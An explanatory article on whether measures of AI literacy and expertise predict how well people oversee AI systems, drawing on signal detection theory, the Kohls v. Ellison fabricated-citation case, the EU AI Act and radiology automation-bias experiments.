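# Do measures of AI literacy and AI expertise predict better human oversight?

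## What oversight, AI literacy and expertise mean, and how a prediction is tested

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that a person, the overseer, checks an AI system's outputs or actions and has the power to correct, reject or stop them. An overseer might be a radiologist reading a scan that software has already marked, or a programmer reviewing code that a chatbot wrote. Laws, employers and safety plans rely on overseers, often on the assumption that people who know more about AI will do the job better. Researchers can test this assumption by measuring people's knowledge of AI with questionnaires and exams, counting how many of a system's errors the same people catch in experiments, and checking whether the knowledge scores predict the number of errors caught.

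Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) give a fuller definition in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework that grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. They define oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when necessary, which requires somebody to hold the role. They judge it by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Oversight can succeed at three levels, each harder than the last. In a handover, the person takes control when the system fails. In error detection, the person spots inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person also leaves good outputs alone, and human and machine together do better than either would separately.

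### A missed error in *Kohls v. Ellison*

A lawsuit in Minnesota shows how error detection can fail. The state's attorney general hired Jeff Hancock, co-director of Stanford University's Cyber Policy Center, to support a Minnesota law on deepfakes, which are realistic fakes made with AI (Law360, *Stanford AI Expert Reamed For Erroneous AI-Generated Brief*, 2025). Hancock used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to help with a first draft of his declaration. He typed "cite" in his prompts wherever he meant to add a reference later. According to Law360's *4 Do's And Don'ts For Trial Lawyers Using Generative AI* (2025), he did not notice when the model filled those gaps, including one for an article he had written himself, with invented material.

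Hancock submitted the declaration under penalty of perjury. It cited two papers that do not exist and named the wrong authors for another, according to *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions to Exclusion* (Dyer, Karim and Park, 2025). Judge Laura Provinzino excluded the declaration in January 2025, but she did not dispute that Hancock was qualified to give an expert opinion on AI and deepfakes (eDiscovery Today, *Expert on AI*, 2025).

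Hancock studied AI for a living, used it, and knew the literature well enough to have written part of it. A quiz on whether chatbots invent references would probably not have identified him as someone likely to miss invented references. Gaube and colleagues say that monitoring succeeds only if the right information is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. The information was available here, since anyone could have looked the references up. But Hancock knew and agreed with the claims they supported, so nothing in the argument itself looked wrong.

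This case does not establish that knowledge of AI is useless to an overseer, because the court record does not show how many invented references Hancock had caught on other occasions, or how someone who knew less would have fared with the same draft. Testing whether people who know more about AI oversee it better requires many people, many outputs, a score for each person and some care about what that score measures.

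### Four kinds of knowledge

"Expert on AI" can mean several things, and studies often mix them.

AI literacy is general knowledge and skill in understanding, using and judging AI, without the ability to build it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 2020 paper by Long and Magerko, who set out the competencies a non-expert needs. A 2021 review by Ng and colleagues sorted the literature under four headings: understanding AI, using it, evaluating AI and creating things with it, and AI ethics. Since evaluation is on that list, the claim that AI-literate people evaluate AI better is close to true by definition. Whether people with higher literacy scores evaluate AI better is still an open question, because most of those scores come from people rating themselves.

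AI expertise is technical knowledge of how AI systems are built, trained and tested. AI experience is how much a person has used AI tools. A heavy user may know nothing about training data. Through use, they may have learned where the tool makes mistakes, or they may have learned to stop checking for mistakes. Task expertise is skill in the work itself, such as reading scans or writing software.

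Hancock's case shows how easy these are to confuse. His posts and the judge's remarks suggest high AI literacy and high task expertise, but they are little evidence of whether he could train a language model. A professional programmer who uses AI assistants every day and reads about how they work will score high on all four. If a study measures only that person's AI literacy, researchers may mistake an effect of programming skill for an effect of literacy.

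Different kinds of expertise may also matter for different oversight jobs. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which a radiologist corrects one patient's AI-written report, from systemic oversight, in which a developer watches for a decline in the system's performance across many cases. They expect domain experts to judge outputs using their knowledge of the field and the context, and developers to monitor technical functions against benchmarks. So a measure of technical expertise could predict how well developers do their oversight job but not how well radiologists do theirs.

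### Automation bias, over-reliance and under-reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking other evidence. It predates modern AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) draws on findings from aviation and monitoring tasks, where people deferred to automated systems that contained no AI. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) examines the European Union's AI Act, which names the bias in a provision on overseers' awareness.

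The bias produces two kinds of error, according to human-factors research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). A person makes an error of commission by following wrong advice, and an error of omission by missing a problem that the machine did not flag. Suppose that software highlights possible bleeding on head scans. A radiologist makes an error of commission by reporting a bleed because the software highlighted a harmless shadow, and an error of omission by passing over a real bleed because the software left it unmarked. Hancock made an error of commission when he let the model's false references stand. General knowledge of AI may help less against errors of omission, because there is no suspicious output to react to. Knowing that the software is fallible helps only if it prompts the radiologist to check the whole scan, and the radiologist must still be able to read it.

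Over-reliance means accepting wrong AI outputs, and under-reliance means rejecting right ones. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, also count it as over-reliance when people delegate work they should not. They stress that over-reliance is a behaviour, not a feeling. Trust may lead to it, but a person who distrusts a chatbot may still paste in its answer to save time. A survey of how far people trust AI therefore does not measure over-reliance.

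Automation bias is one of several causes of over-reliance. A person may examine an output carefully and still accept it because they don't know enough to see what is wrong with it. Ibrahim and colleagues mention both a lack of time to evaluate outputs and limited education about where systems tend to fail as reasons skilled professionals accept plausible errors. Only the second explanation gives a reason to expect that AI literacy will help.

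The number of errors an overseer accepts is a poor measure of their oversight on its own, because anyone can avoid over-reliance by rejecting everything the system produces.

### Error discrimination and the threshold

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made on uncertain evidence, deals with this problem. It took its modern form in the early 1950s. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed using it to study how people detect a system's errors, in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*.

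The theory assumes that every output arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Faulty outputs arouse more on average, but some sound outputs arouse more than some faulty ones. The reviewer rejects any output that arouses more suspicion than a certain level, called the threshold. Error discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the difference between the average suspicion aroused by faulty outputs and by sound ones, measured in standard deviations. A reviewer with a d′ of zero cannot tell faulty outputs from sound ones.

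Two observable rates are enough to estimate both quantities. The hit rate, H, is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer rejects. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here c is the threshold. When c is zero, the threshold lies midway between the two averages. The higher c is, the more suspicious the reviewer must be before rejecting anything.

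Take 100 outputs, of which 10 are faulty, and two people who review all of them.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs caught (of 10) | 4 | 6 |
| Sound outputs wrongly rejected (of 90) | 9 | 20 |
| Hit rate, H | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| False-alarm rate, F | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| d′ | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| Threshold, c | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| Total mistakes | 15 | 24 |

For A, z(0.40) is −0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28, a difference of 1.03. For B, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.22) is about −0.77, a difference of 1.02. B is therefore no better than A at telling faulty cases from sound ones. B catches 50% more faults than A because B has a lower threshold for rejecting, but B also rejects more sound cases and makes 24 mistakes to A's 15. In a study that counted only catches, B would look like the better overseer.

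The total number of mistakes is not a reliable measure either. Someone who approved all 100 outputs without reading them would make only 10 mistakes, fewer than either reviewer, while doing no oversight.

B may still be the right person to employ. Suppose that a missed fault costs k times as much as a false alarm. A's six misses and nine false alarms then cost 6k + 9, B's four misses and twenty false alarms cost 4k + 20, and B is cheaper once k is above 5.5. If the outputs are drug doses, k could be far higher than that. Peh and colleagues give the general rule for the best threshold: reject an output when the evidence is at least β* times likelier to come from a faulty output than from a sound one, where

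β* = (share sound ÷ share faulty) × (stakes on a sound output ÷ stakes on a faulty one)

The stakes on a sound output are the value of passing it plus the loss from rejecting it, and the stakes on a faulty one are the value of catching it plus the loss from missing it. With nine sound outputs for every faulty one and equal stakes, β* is 9, and a reviewer with a d′ of 1 should reject almost nothing. Under the theory's usual assumption of two normal curves of equal width, A rejects at a ratio of about 2.2 and B at about 1.3. A's threshold is therefore right if the stakes on a faulty output are about four times those on a sound one, and B's is right if they are about seven times. An employer can often move a reviewer's threshold by instruction, but raising d′ is harder.

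*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found the same separation in AI models checking another system's recommendations. Five models made 4,551 judgments on 19 tasks, and they could always see the evidence that exposed each planted error. The experimenters varied how thoroughly the recommending system described its own checking. On average, the models caught at least 99% of errors at every level of detail. But in the most susceptible model, wrongful rejection of correct answers rose from 58% to 96% as the descriptions grew more detailed. Scoring that model only on the errors it caught would have missed this problem, although the study tested AI models rather than people.

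An oversight experiment that shows people only wrong AI answers cannot separate reviewers who can tell right answers from wrong ones from reviewers who reject everything. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, describes the same defect in a memory test where a person sees 25 faces, all studied earlier, and answers "yes" to every one. That person may have a perfect memory or none, and the test cannot show which. Wixted calls this mistake surprisingly common.

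Definitions also vary. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a hit is the acceptance of correct advice, so a high threshold means reluctance to accept advice rather than reluctance to reject it. The analysis also covers only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's, so it excludes every case where both started with the same mistake.

When there are few faults, a reviewer may catch all or none of them, which makes z infinite. The usual correction, which Peh and colleagues also recommend, adds half a case to each count. But this gives the person who approved all 100 outputs unread a d′ of about 0.85, nearly as high as A's. That is a good reason to follow Peh and colleagues' advice to estimate d′ across several tasks.

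### Predictive validity

Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts the behaviour it should forecast. To test it for AI literacy, a researcher gives people a literacy test and then has them review a batch of outputs containing seeded faults, which are errors the researcher plants so that the right answers are known. The researcher then calculates the correlation, r, between the literacy scores and d′, and ideally also between the scores and the threshold. A positive correlation with d′ means that people with higher literacy scores tend to be better at telling faulty outputs from sound ones. If higher scores go only with a lower threshold, the more literate people are more suspicious, like reviewer B, but no better at telling the two apart.

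A correlation of 0.3 would be respectable in much of psychology, but the score would account for only 9% of the variation between people (0.3 squared). If an employer chose the higher scorer of two random candidates, that person would be better at telling correct AI output from incorrect about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Peh and colleagues recount that early testers considered a test valid for whatever it predicted. Later theorists also wanted evidence for the particular way a score is interpreted and used. The psychologist Samuel Messick named two main threats to validity: a test may leave out part of what it is meant to measure, or its scores may depend on something else. A literacy quiz is open to both. It can test whether people know what a hallucination is (a fabrication that a model states as fact) without testing whether they can find one, and people may score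 well simply because they are good at quizzes. On the first threat, Peh and colleagues write that knowing that models hallucinate is "not the same as catching a hallucination in one's own work".

They are developing a commercial test to close this gap. The test uses code to insert errors into an AI's draft, because the model refused when they told it to state falsehoods. Candidates must catch the errors and leave correct content alone. So far the supporting evidence comes from simulated candidates, so nobody yet knows whether the scores predict what people do at work. That prediction is difficult for any measure of this kind, because a participant in an experiment usually knows that checking is the task, whereas Hancock was trying to finish a declaration.

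Even if a large study with a reliable test found that people with higher AI literacy have a higher d′, it would not show that teaching AI literacy improves oversight. Careful people may be more likely both to read about AI and to check references, in which case a course would raise their colleagues' literacy scores without improving their error detection. Task expertise could produce the same pattern if people who are good at their work also learn about new tools first. Detecting errors might also increase AI literacy, because someone who keeps catching a chatbot's mistakes learns about chatbots.

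For hiring, this may not matter much. An employer can use any score that predicts d′, whatever the reason, provided it adds to what the employer already knows about the candidates. A training programme needs evidence that the training improves d′. The direct way to get it is to assign people at random to a literacy course or a comparable activity, then compare how well the two groups separate faulty outputs from sound ones. Comparing only how many faulty outputs each group catches would not be enough, because a course about AI's failures could lead people to flag more outputs of both kinds without getting better at telling them apart.

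## The view that knowing about AI makes a better overseer

People who hold this view argue that knowing how AI systems fail helps a person decide what to check. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text, so a court case it invents is as fluent and neatly formatted as a real one. Sloppy memos written by people usually contain more mistakes than tidy ones, so readers check them harder. Readers who don't know how chatbots work will apply the same rule to a chatbot's memo, where it no longer helps, while those who do know will check the tidy memo too.

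*What is AI Literacy?* (Long and Magerko, 2020) is the founding statement of this view. Long and Magerko read 150 documents, including university syllabi, textbooks, opinion polls and studies of how people perceive AI, and asked what a person with no technical background should know. They defined AI literacy as the skills that let people "critically evaluate AI technologies", communicate and work with AI, and use it as a tool at home and at work. They listed 17 competencies, such as recognising that a product contains AI and understanding that training data shapes a system's results. They did not think most people would need to program AI.

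The competency closest to oversight is knowing AI's strengths and weaknesses. Long and Magerko argue that people who know which tasks AI does well can better decide when to trust it. People without that knowledge still form theories of how the system works, and they act on these "folk theories" whether or not the theories are accurate. One common mistake is the Eliza effect, in which people see a system get impressive results by simple means and credit it with far more intelligence than it has.

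### From knowing how AI fails to catching its errors

Suppose a chatbot drafts a briefing containing 100 factual statements, 10 of them false, and the reviewer has time to look up 20. A reviewer who knows that chatbots fabricate things will expect some false statements, however well the briefing reads. But that expectation alone makes the reviewer more suspicious of every statement equally, so it doesn't help them choose which 20 to look up.

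Knowing which kinds of statement to check helps more. Chatbots are more likely to invent exact details, such as references, quotations and figures on obscure subjects, than to get a famous fact wrong. Suppose 30 of the 100 statements are of this kind, including 8 of the 10 false ones. A reviewer who checks 20 statements at random will find 2 false ones on average, while one who checks 20 of the risky 30 will find more than 5. Neither rejects more true statements, because looking up a true statement confirms it. The second reviewer therefore has better error discrimination, despite knowing no more about the subject of the briefing. This is the best argument for the view, because it explains how general knowledge of AI could improve d′ and not just make people warier.

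Discounting confident wording could also help a reviewer. Long and Magerko cite research in which people judged a system more intelligent when it explained a choice by saying "it seemed like something you would enjoy" than when it gave a similarity percentage. If a chatbot sounds equally sure of its true and false statements, its tone doesn't help the reviewer tell them apart, and reacting to it adds noise to the reviewer's judgments.

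The last step is effort. A reviewer who expects errors may make time for 40 checks instead of 20, and even random checking would find 4 false statements instead of 2. This is the least secure step, because it depends on people acting on what they know when they are busy.

The argument also depends on the knowledge being correct. If the reviewer concentrates on the wrong 30 statements, which contain only one of the 10 false ones, 20 checks will find fewer than one false statement on average, which is worse than picking at random. Knowledge of AI's weaknesses goes out of date quickly. In 2020 Long and Magerko wrote that AI was good at finding patterns in large amounts of data and at repetitive tasks, while people remained better at most work requiring creativity, emotion or social interaction. That was a reasonable summary at the time, but anyone still relying on it would be a poor judge of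 what a current chatbot gets wrong.

Long and Magerko offered their list of 17 competencies as a starting point for research. They did not test whether people who have these competencies catch more errors.

### People who know less about AI are keener to use it

Most people expect those who know more about AI to be more receptive to it. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) asked four groups, including LinkedIn users and business students, and between 64% and 74% of each group predicted this. All 36 executives they surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers with higher AI literacy.

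Seven studies mostly found the opposite. The first compared an index of AI talent with a survey of attitudes to AI products across 27 countries. The index was built from job titles, coursework and online programming activity. The correlation was about −0.60. When one country's talent score was double another's, its share of favourable answers was on average about 6 percentage points lower, or under 4 points lower after adjusting for income, schooling and life expectancy. The index is closer to a measure of AI expertise than of AI literacy, and a pattern across countries may not hold for individuals within them.

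The other six studies tested individuals with 17 or 25 multiple-choice questions. For the shorter test, Tully and colleagues had two chatbots write questions on each of Long and Magerko's 17 competencies and chose the best question for each. The results of five of these studies are below, with correlations calculated from the test statistics that Tully and colleagues report.

| Participants | Measure of receptivity to AI | Change per extra correct answer | Correlation with AI literacy |
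|---|---|---|---|
| 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use a chatbot for written assignments (1 to 5) | −0.05 | −0.23 |
| 401 online workers | Reported use of AI tools over six months (1 to 5) | −0.09 | −0.28 |
| 1,006 people, representative of the US | Preference for AI over a human on five tasks (1 to 7) | −0.10 | −0.32 |
| 1,000 online participants | General readiness to adopt AI (1 to 7) | −0.04 | −0.07 |
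| 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a human on 26 tasks (1 to 7) | −0.05 | −0.19 |

In the representative American sample, people who answered ten more questions correctly were on average one point less inclined towards AI on the seven-point scale, which is a noticeable difference. The correlation of −0.07 in the fourth row is close to zero.

Tully and colleagues think AI seems magical to people who don't understand it. They asked the American sample to rate statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", and people who scored lower on AI literacy agreed more (a correlation of −0.34). In their statistical model, this sense of magic accounted for roughly 10% to 30% of the link between literacy and receptivity. A later study added feelings of awe to the explanation. The idea fits well with the Eliza effect, and it suggests that learning how AI works could stop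 people from being dazzled by it.

However, in the study of 1,000 online participants, the high scorers rated AI as more capable than the low scorers did and feared it less, so expecting more errors was not why they were less keen on it. The argument from failure modes holds only if people who know more about AI are more alert to its mistakes, and these results provide no evidence of that.

The seventh study is even harder to interpret as support for this view. Its 1,006 participants, members of a consumer panel, said whether they would prefer a person or an AI system to make the key decision in ten tasks. Half the participants saw tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece for a news outlet. In this group, preference for AI fell by 0.12 points with each extra correct answer. The other half saw tasks such as checking facts and verifying sources for a news outlet,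 and their preference for AI rose by 0.08 points with each extra correct answer. In the second group, then, more literate participants were more willing to hand over a set of tasks that included verification. This could be good judgment or misplaced confidence, depending on how well AI does those tasks, which the study did not measure.

None of the seven studies asked people to find errors in an AI system's work, so their findings on receptivity don't show who would detect errors. A student who uses a chatbot for the first draft of an essay may catch every error it makes, while one who refuses to use it has none to catch. The undergraduates' scale mixes delegation with checking, because its top answer was to submit the chatbot's essay as written and the next one down was to check the facts first. An average over four assignments therefore can't distinguish students who delegate a lot from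 students who don't check.

The studies also do not show what teaching AI literacy would do, because Tully and colleagues measured literacy and did not try to change it. They call for research on whether literacy programmes affect receptivity. Among the 401 online workers, AI literacy correlated at 0.51 with general knowledge of subjects such as history and biology. AI literacy was still linked to AI use after adjustment for general knowledge, but without that adjustment, researchers studying oversight could mistake well-informed people for people who understand AI.

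### What the EU AI Act requires

Three articles of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, rely on the view that knowing about AI makes a better overseer. The EU has since amended the rules through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The Act divides duties between providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, the organisations that use them.

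Article 4, on AI literacy, has applied since February 2025. It covers providers and deployers of AI systems generally, including an office that uses a chatbot to draft letters. It originally required them to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Under the amended text, they must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy of their staff" and of others who operate the systems for them. They should consider those people's existing knowledge and training, the setting, and the people on whom the system will be used. Under the amendment, they also need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

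The Act's definition of AI literacy, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, covers the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. It does not mention evaluating outputs, the first element of Long and Magerko's definition, so an employee could meet it without having caught a fabricated reference. A 2026 policy paper from interface, a European think tank, argues that the softer duty reduces employers' legal exposure but still leaves them without a practical definition of AI literacy.

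Articles 14 and 26 apply only to high-risk systems. These include AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products and AI used in areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* reports that the European Commission has estimated them at 5% to 15% of the AI systems on the EU market. Of the three articles, only Article 4 applies to the rest.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

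- understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and spot anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it

The first three concern knowledge, and the last two concern the power to act. The first is nearly the same as Long and Magerko's competency on AI's strengths and weaknesses.

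Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). It does not specify whether competence means knowing about AI or knowing about the work. A hospital could reasonably read it as requiring a radiologist, a data scientist, or a radiologist who has taken a course in AI.

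The amendments postponed Article 14 and Article 26(2) without changing their wording. Both articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses in areas such as education and asylum, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. As of December 2026, the weakened literacy duty is the only one of the three that applies. None of the three articles requires an employer to test whether its overseers catch errors.

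### The evidence behind the law

The European Commission intends AI literacy to help with human oversight. Its *AI Literacy Questions and Answers* describes Article 4 of the AI Act as reinforcing the Act's provisions on human oversight, and adds that Article 4 does not oblige employers to measure what their staff know. Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025), summarising the Commission's guidance, says that employees who only use generative AI still need training on risks such as hallucination, which applies the argument that knowing how AI fails helps people oversee it.

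Evidence for the link is much harder to find in the legislative record. The reference to automation bias first appeared in the Commission's draft of April 2021, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* finds little in the Act's history to explain why. The European Parliament gave the fullest explanation in an opinion. It warned that people may trust AI more than their own judgment, and cited unnamed "experiments" as showing that this can give AI a larger role than its designers intended and leave people with fewer chances to practise their skills. The Parliament concluded that high-risk systems need safe design and human oversight "based on appropriate training" to overcome automation bias.

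The experiments in that passage are evidence of a problem, but the Parliament cited nothing to show that training solves it. The passage no longer appears in the final Act's recital on oversight. Telling overseers about automation bias may help them resist it, but they can still have the bias after learning about it.

In the recital explaining why it weakened Article 4, the European Union calls AI literacy "crucial" for informed decisions about deploying AI, but says that strict obligations would not suit every organisation and would burden smaller companies in particular. It cites stakeholders' experience and unspecified compliance data, but does not discuss whether literate staff catch more errors. Neither the original duty nor its weakening is therefore evidence about whether knowing about AI makes someone a better overseer. Lawmakers often have to act before the research is in, and a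 short course on how chatbots fail costs little. However, the course does harm if an employer treats it as a substitute for time to check the AI's output or for people who know the work.

### What the view predicts

If the view is right, people who score higher on a test of AI literacy should be better at telling sound AI outputs from faulty ones, as measured by d′. This is a real prediction only if the literacy test does not itself include finding errors in AI outputs. The advantage should also remain among people with similar general knowledge and task expertise.

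If the argument from failure modes is right, people who score higher on knowledge of AI should have the largest advantage in catching faults typical of AI, such as invented references in a polished document. Their advantage should be smaller for faults that people commonly make too, such as copying a figure into the wrong column. An equal advantage for both would suggest that the high scorers were simply more careful.

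Training should also raise d′, and an hour on how current chatbots fail, with examples, should raise it more than an hour on the history of AI.

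## The view that knowing the task matters more

A reviewer who suspects that an AI system's answer is wrong still has to check it. People who rank task expertise above AI literacy argue that this usually requires being able to reach the right answer without relying on the system, which learning how AI works does not teach. For example, a radiologist can check the answer by reading the scan unaided, and a programmer can do so by working out what the code should do.

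The argument is easiest to put into numbers when there are only two possible answers, as when a doctor and an AI system each classify a heart sound as normal or abnormal. Suppose the doctor listens first and rejects the AI's answer whenever the two disagree. If the AI is wrong, the doctor rejects its answer only when the doctor's own is right. If the AI is right, the doctor rejects its answer only when the doctor's own is wrong. So if the doctor is right with probability q, and the doctor's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, the hit rate is q, the false-alarm rate is 1 − q, and

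d′ = z(q) − z(1 − q) = 2z(q)

A doctor who working alone is right 84% of the time has a d′ of about 2. At 60%, d′ is about 0.5, and for a doctor who is guessing it is zero. The formula doesn't include general knowledge of AI. Expecting errors only moves the threshold. To raise d′, the doctor would need to know which recordings this system tends to get wrong. A doctor who misses the same faint murmurs as the system will catch fewer of its errors than the formula implies.

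Checking an answer takes less knowledge of the task than producing one. Anyone can look up a reference to see whether it exists, and people often recognise a right answer that they could not have found. The psychologists Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), give the example of a puzzle that asks for one word to go with "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few people find "sky" quickly, but everyone can see that it fits, because they already know the words skydive, skylight and skyrocket. Checking therefore still takes some knowledge, which becomes a problem when a system does work beyond its overseer's own skill.

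### Why lessons about AI may not carry over

Anyone who expects an AI literacy course to improve oversight is assuming transfer, in which people apply what they learn in one setting to another. Psychologists have argued for over a century about how often transfer happens.

At the start of the twentieth century, Edward Thorndike and a colleague had people estimate the areas of rectangles and told them the true area after each guess. People improved with practice, but nearly all of them improved less on other shapes than on shapes like the ones they had practised. Thorndike concluded that practice on one task improves another only where the two share identical elements. The National Research Council's *How People Learn* (2000) describes a college student who practised recalling strings of digits for well over a year and went from about seven digits to more than 70. He did this by learning to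 group digits using things he already knew, not by strengthening his memory in general.

Thorndike allowed for one kind of general lesson. Someone who noticed during practice that they tended to guess too low could correct for this with any shape. Knowledge of AI may work the same way. A doctor who has learned that chatbots sound too confident can discount that confidence on any subject, but won't know from this alone which answers are wrong.

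*When and where do we apply what we learn?* (Barnett and Ceci, 2002) gives a more detailed account, sorting a century of conflicting results along nine dimensions. Three describe what people learn, and six describe how far the new setting is from the old in subject, place, time, purpose, company and form. For example, a nurse might pass an online AI literacy quiz and, seven months later, have to judge software's advice about a patient. The subject has changed from computing to medicine, the place from a desk to a ward, the purpose from passing a course to treating someone, and the form from multiple-choice questions to a real patient. Colleagues are also now waiting for a decision. The nurse needs far transfer on all six dimensions, and researchers have found this kind of transfer the hardest to produce.

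Barnett and Ceci found substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions, but they thought it misguided to estimate a single figure for far transfer and noted that nobody had tested many of the conditions that matter most. Later reviewers were more pessimistic. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) pooled studies of whether chess, music and memory training improve children's thinking and school results. The effects were small to moderate, and they were smaller in better-designed studies, such as those that also gave the comparison group an activity. *Cognitive Training*, a 2022 review of meta-analyses, found no far transfer in any kind of cognitive training studied.

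These reviews are only indirect evidence against literacy courses, because they concern attempts to sharpen general abilities, while a literacy course mostly teaches facts. Thorndike would have expected a lesson on how chatbots invent references to help people check a chatbot's references, since the lesson and the job share nearly everything, but not to help anyone read a mammogram. The argument from failure modes is therefore compatible with transfer theory, but only where the lesson resembles the work.

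The same theory implies that task expertise has limits. Expert radiologists are better than novices at telling medical images apart, but *The Holistic Processing Account of Visual Expertise in Medical Image Perception*, a 2017 review, concludes that this kind of visual skill is specific to its field. A hospital therefore can't assume that someone who reads chest X-rays well will also be good at overseeing software that analyzes heart sounds.

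### When experience produces skill

Years in a job do not guarantee skill at it. Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuitive judgment failed, while Klein had studied experts who judged well, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed, and concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust when the situation contains cues that reliably indicate what is going on and the expert has had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, clear feedback.

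Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. Someone picking individual stocks does not meet them, because a share's price already reflects any public information that would predict it. Feedback can also mislead. In the early twentieth century, one physician often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling the patient's tongue. His predictions came true because he spread the disease by not washing his hands between patients. A hospital's feedback could mislead in a similar way if it judged its software against reports that radiologists had written with the software's help.

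Kahneman and Klein also describe "fractionated expertise", in which a professional is skilled at only some parts of a job. They think this is the norm, and give physicians as one example. This is a problem for the view that task expertise makes a good overseer, because reading a scan and judging when software has misread it may be different skills. Radiologists can learn to read scans by checking their readings against biopsies and later scans. To learn when the software fails, they must find out which of its suggestions were wrong. If they accepted a wrong one and sent the patient home, they may not find out for months, if ever, and by then the supplier may have updated the software. Even good feedback may not be enough. *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, a 2026 study, reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

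Overseers also cannot rely on their own confidence. Confidence often depends on how consistent the available information is, regardless of its quality, and people cannot tell from how an intuition feels whether it comes from skill.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms and brain scans

Medicine offers the best evidence, because researchers can compare doctors with different amounts of experience on cases with known answers. In a 2023 experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

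| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Minimum d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 0 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.2 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.8 |

When the AI's suggestions were right, the three groups of radiologists did almost equally well. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced group got more than twice as many ratings right as the inexperienced group. A hospital that tested its radiologists only on correct suggestions would have missed this difference.

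The last column is a rough calculation from the group averages. A wrong rating after a correct suggestion counts as a false alarm, because the radiologist rejected good advice, and these rates were about 20%, 19% and 18%. A correct rating after a wrong suggestion counts as a hit, because the radiologist caught the error. Some radiologists may have rejected a wrong suggestion and then chosen another wrong rating, so the true hit rates and d′ could be higher. The very experienced radiologists caught more errors without rejecting more correct suggestions, which means they were better at telling wrong suggestions from correct ones, not just more suspicious.

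They still gave the wrong rating to more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. Every reading came with a suggestion, so the experiment also cannot show how well each group would have done alone, or therefore how much harm the wrong suggestions did. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) counts simulated reading experiments as weaker evidence that can suggest hypotheses but not settle them.

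*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller experiment that did include unaided readings. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan twice, once with commercial AI software and once without, at least four weeks apart. On ten of the scans, the software flagged an aneurysm that wasn't there. Without the software, the three inexperienced radiologists were certain in 19 of 30 judgments that the flagged spot had no aneurysm. With it, they were certain in only 7. The three very experienced radiologists were certain in 19 of 30 judgments both with and without the software.

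Each group had only three radiologists, so one unusual person could change the result, but it agrees with the mammogram experiment. Relying on the software also had benefits. The inexperienced radiologists found 69% of the real aneurysms alone and all of them with the AI's help, while the very experienced ones improved from 94% to 97%.

Experienced doctors' resistance to bad advice may also lead them to ignore good advice, but this is less clear. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Misleading advice lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points among non-experts judging art and by 7 points among professionals in a dermatology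 task. But when they had started out wrong, the professionals took correct advice only about 10% of the time, compared with 31% for the non-experts. The professionals seem to have been less influenced by both good and bad advice, although the two tasks are too different for a firm comparison.

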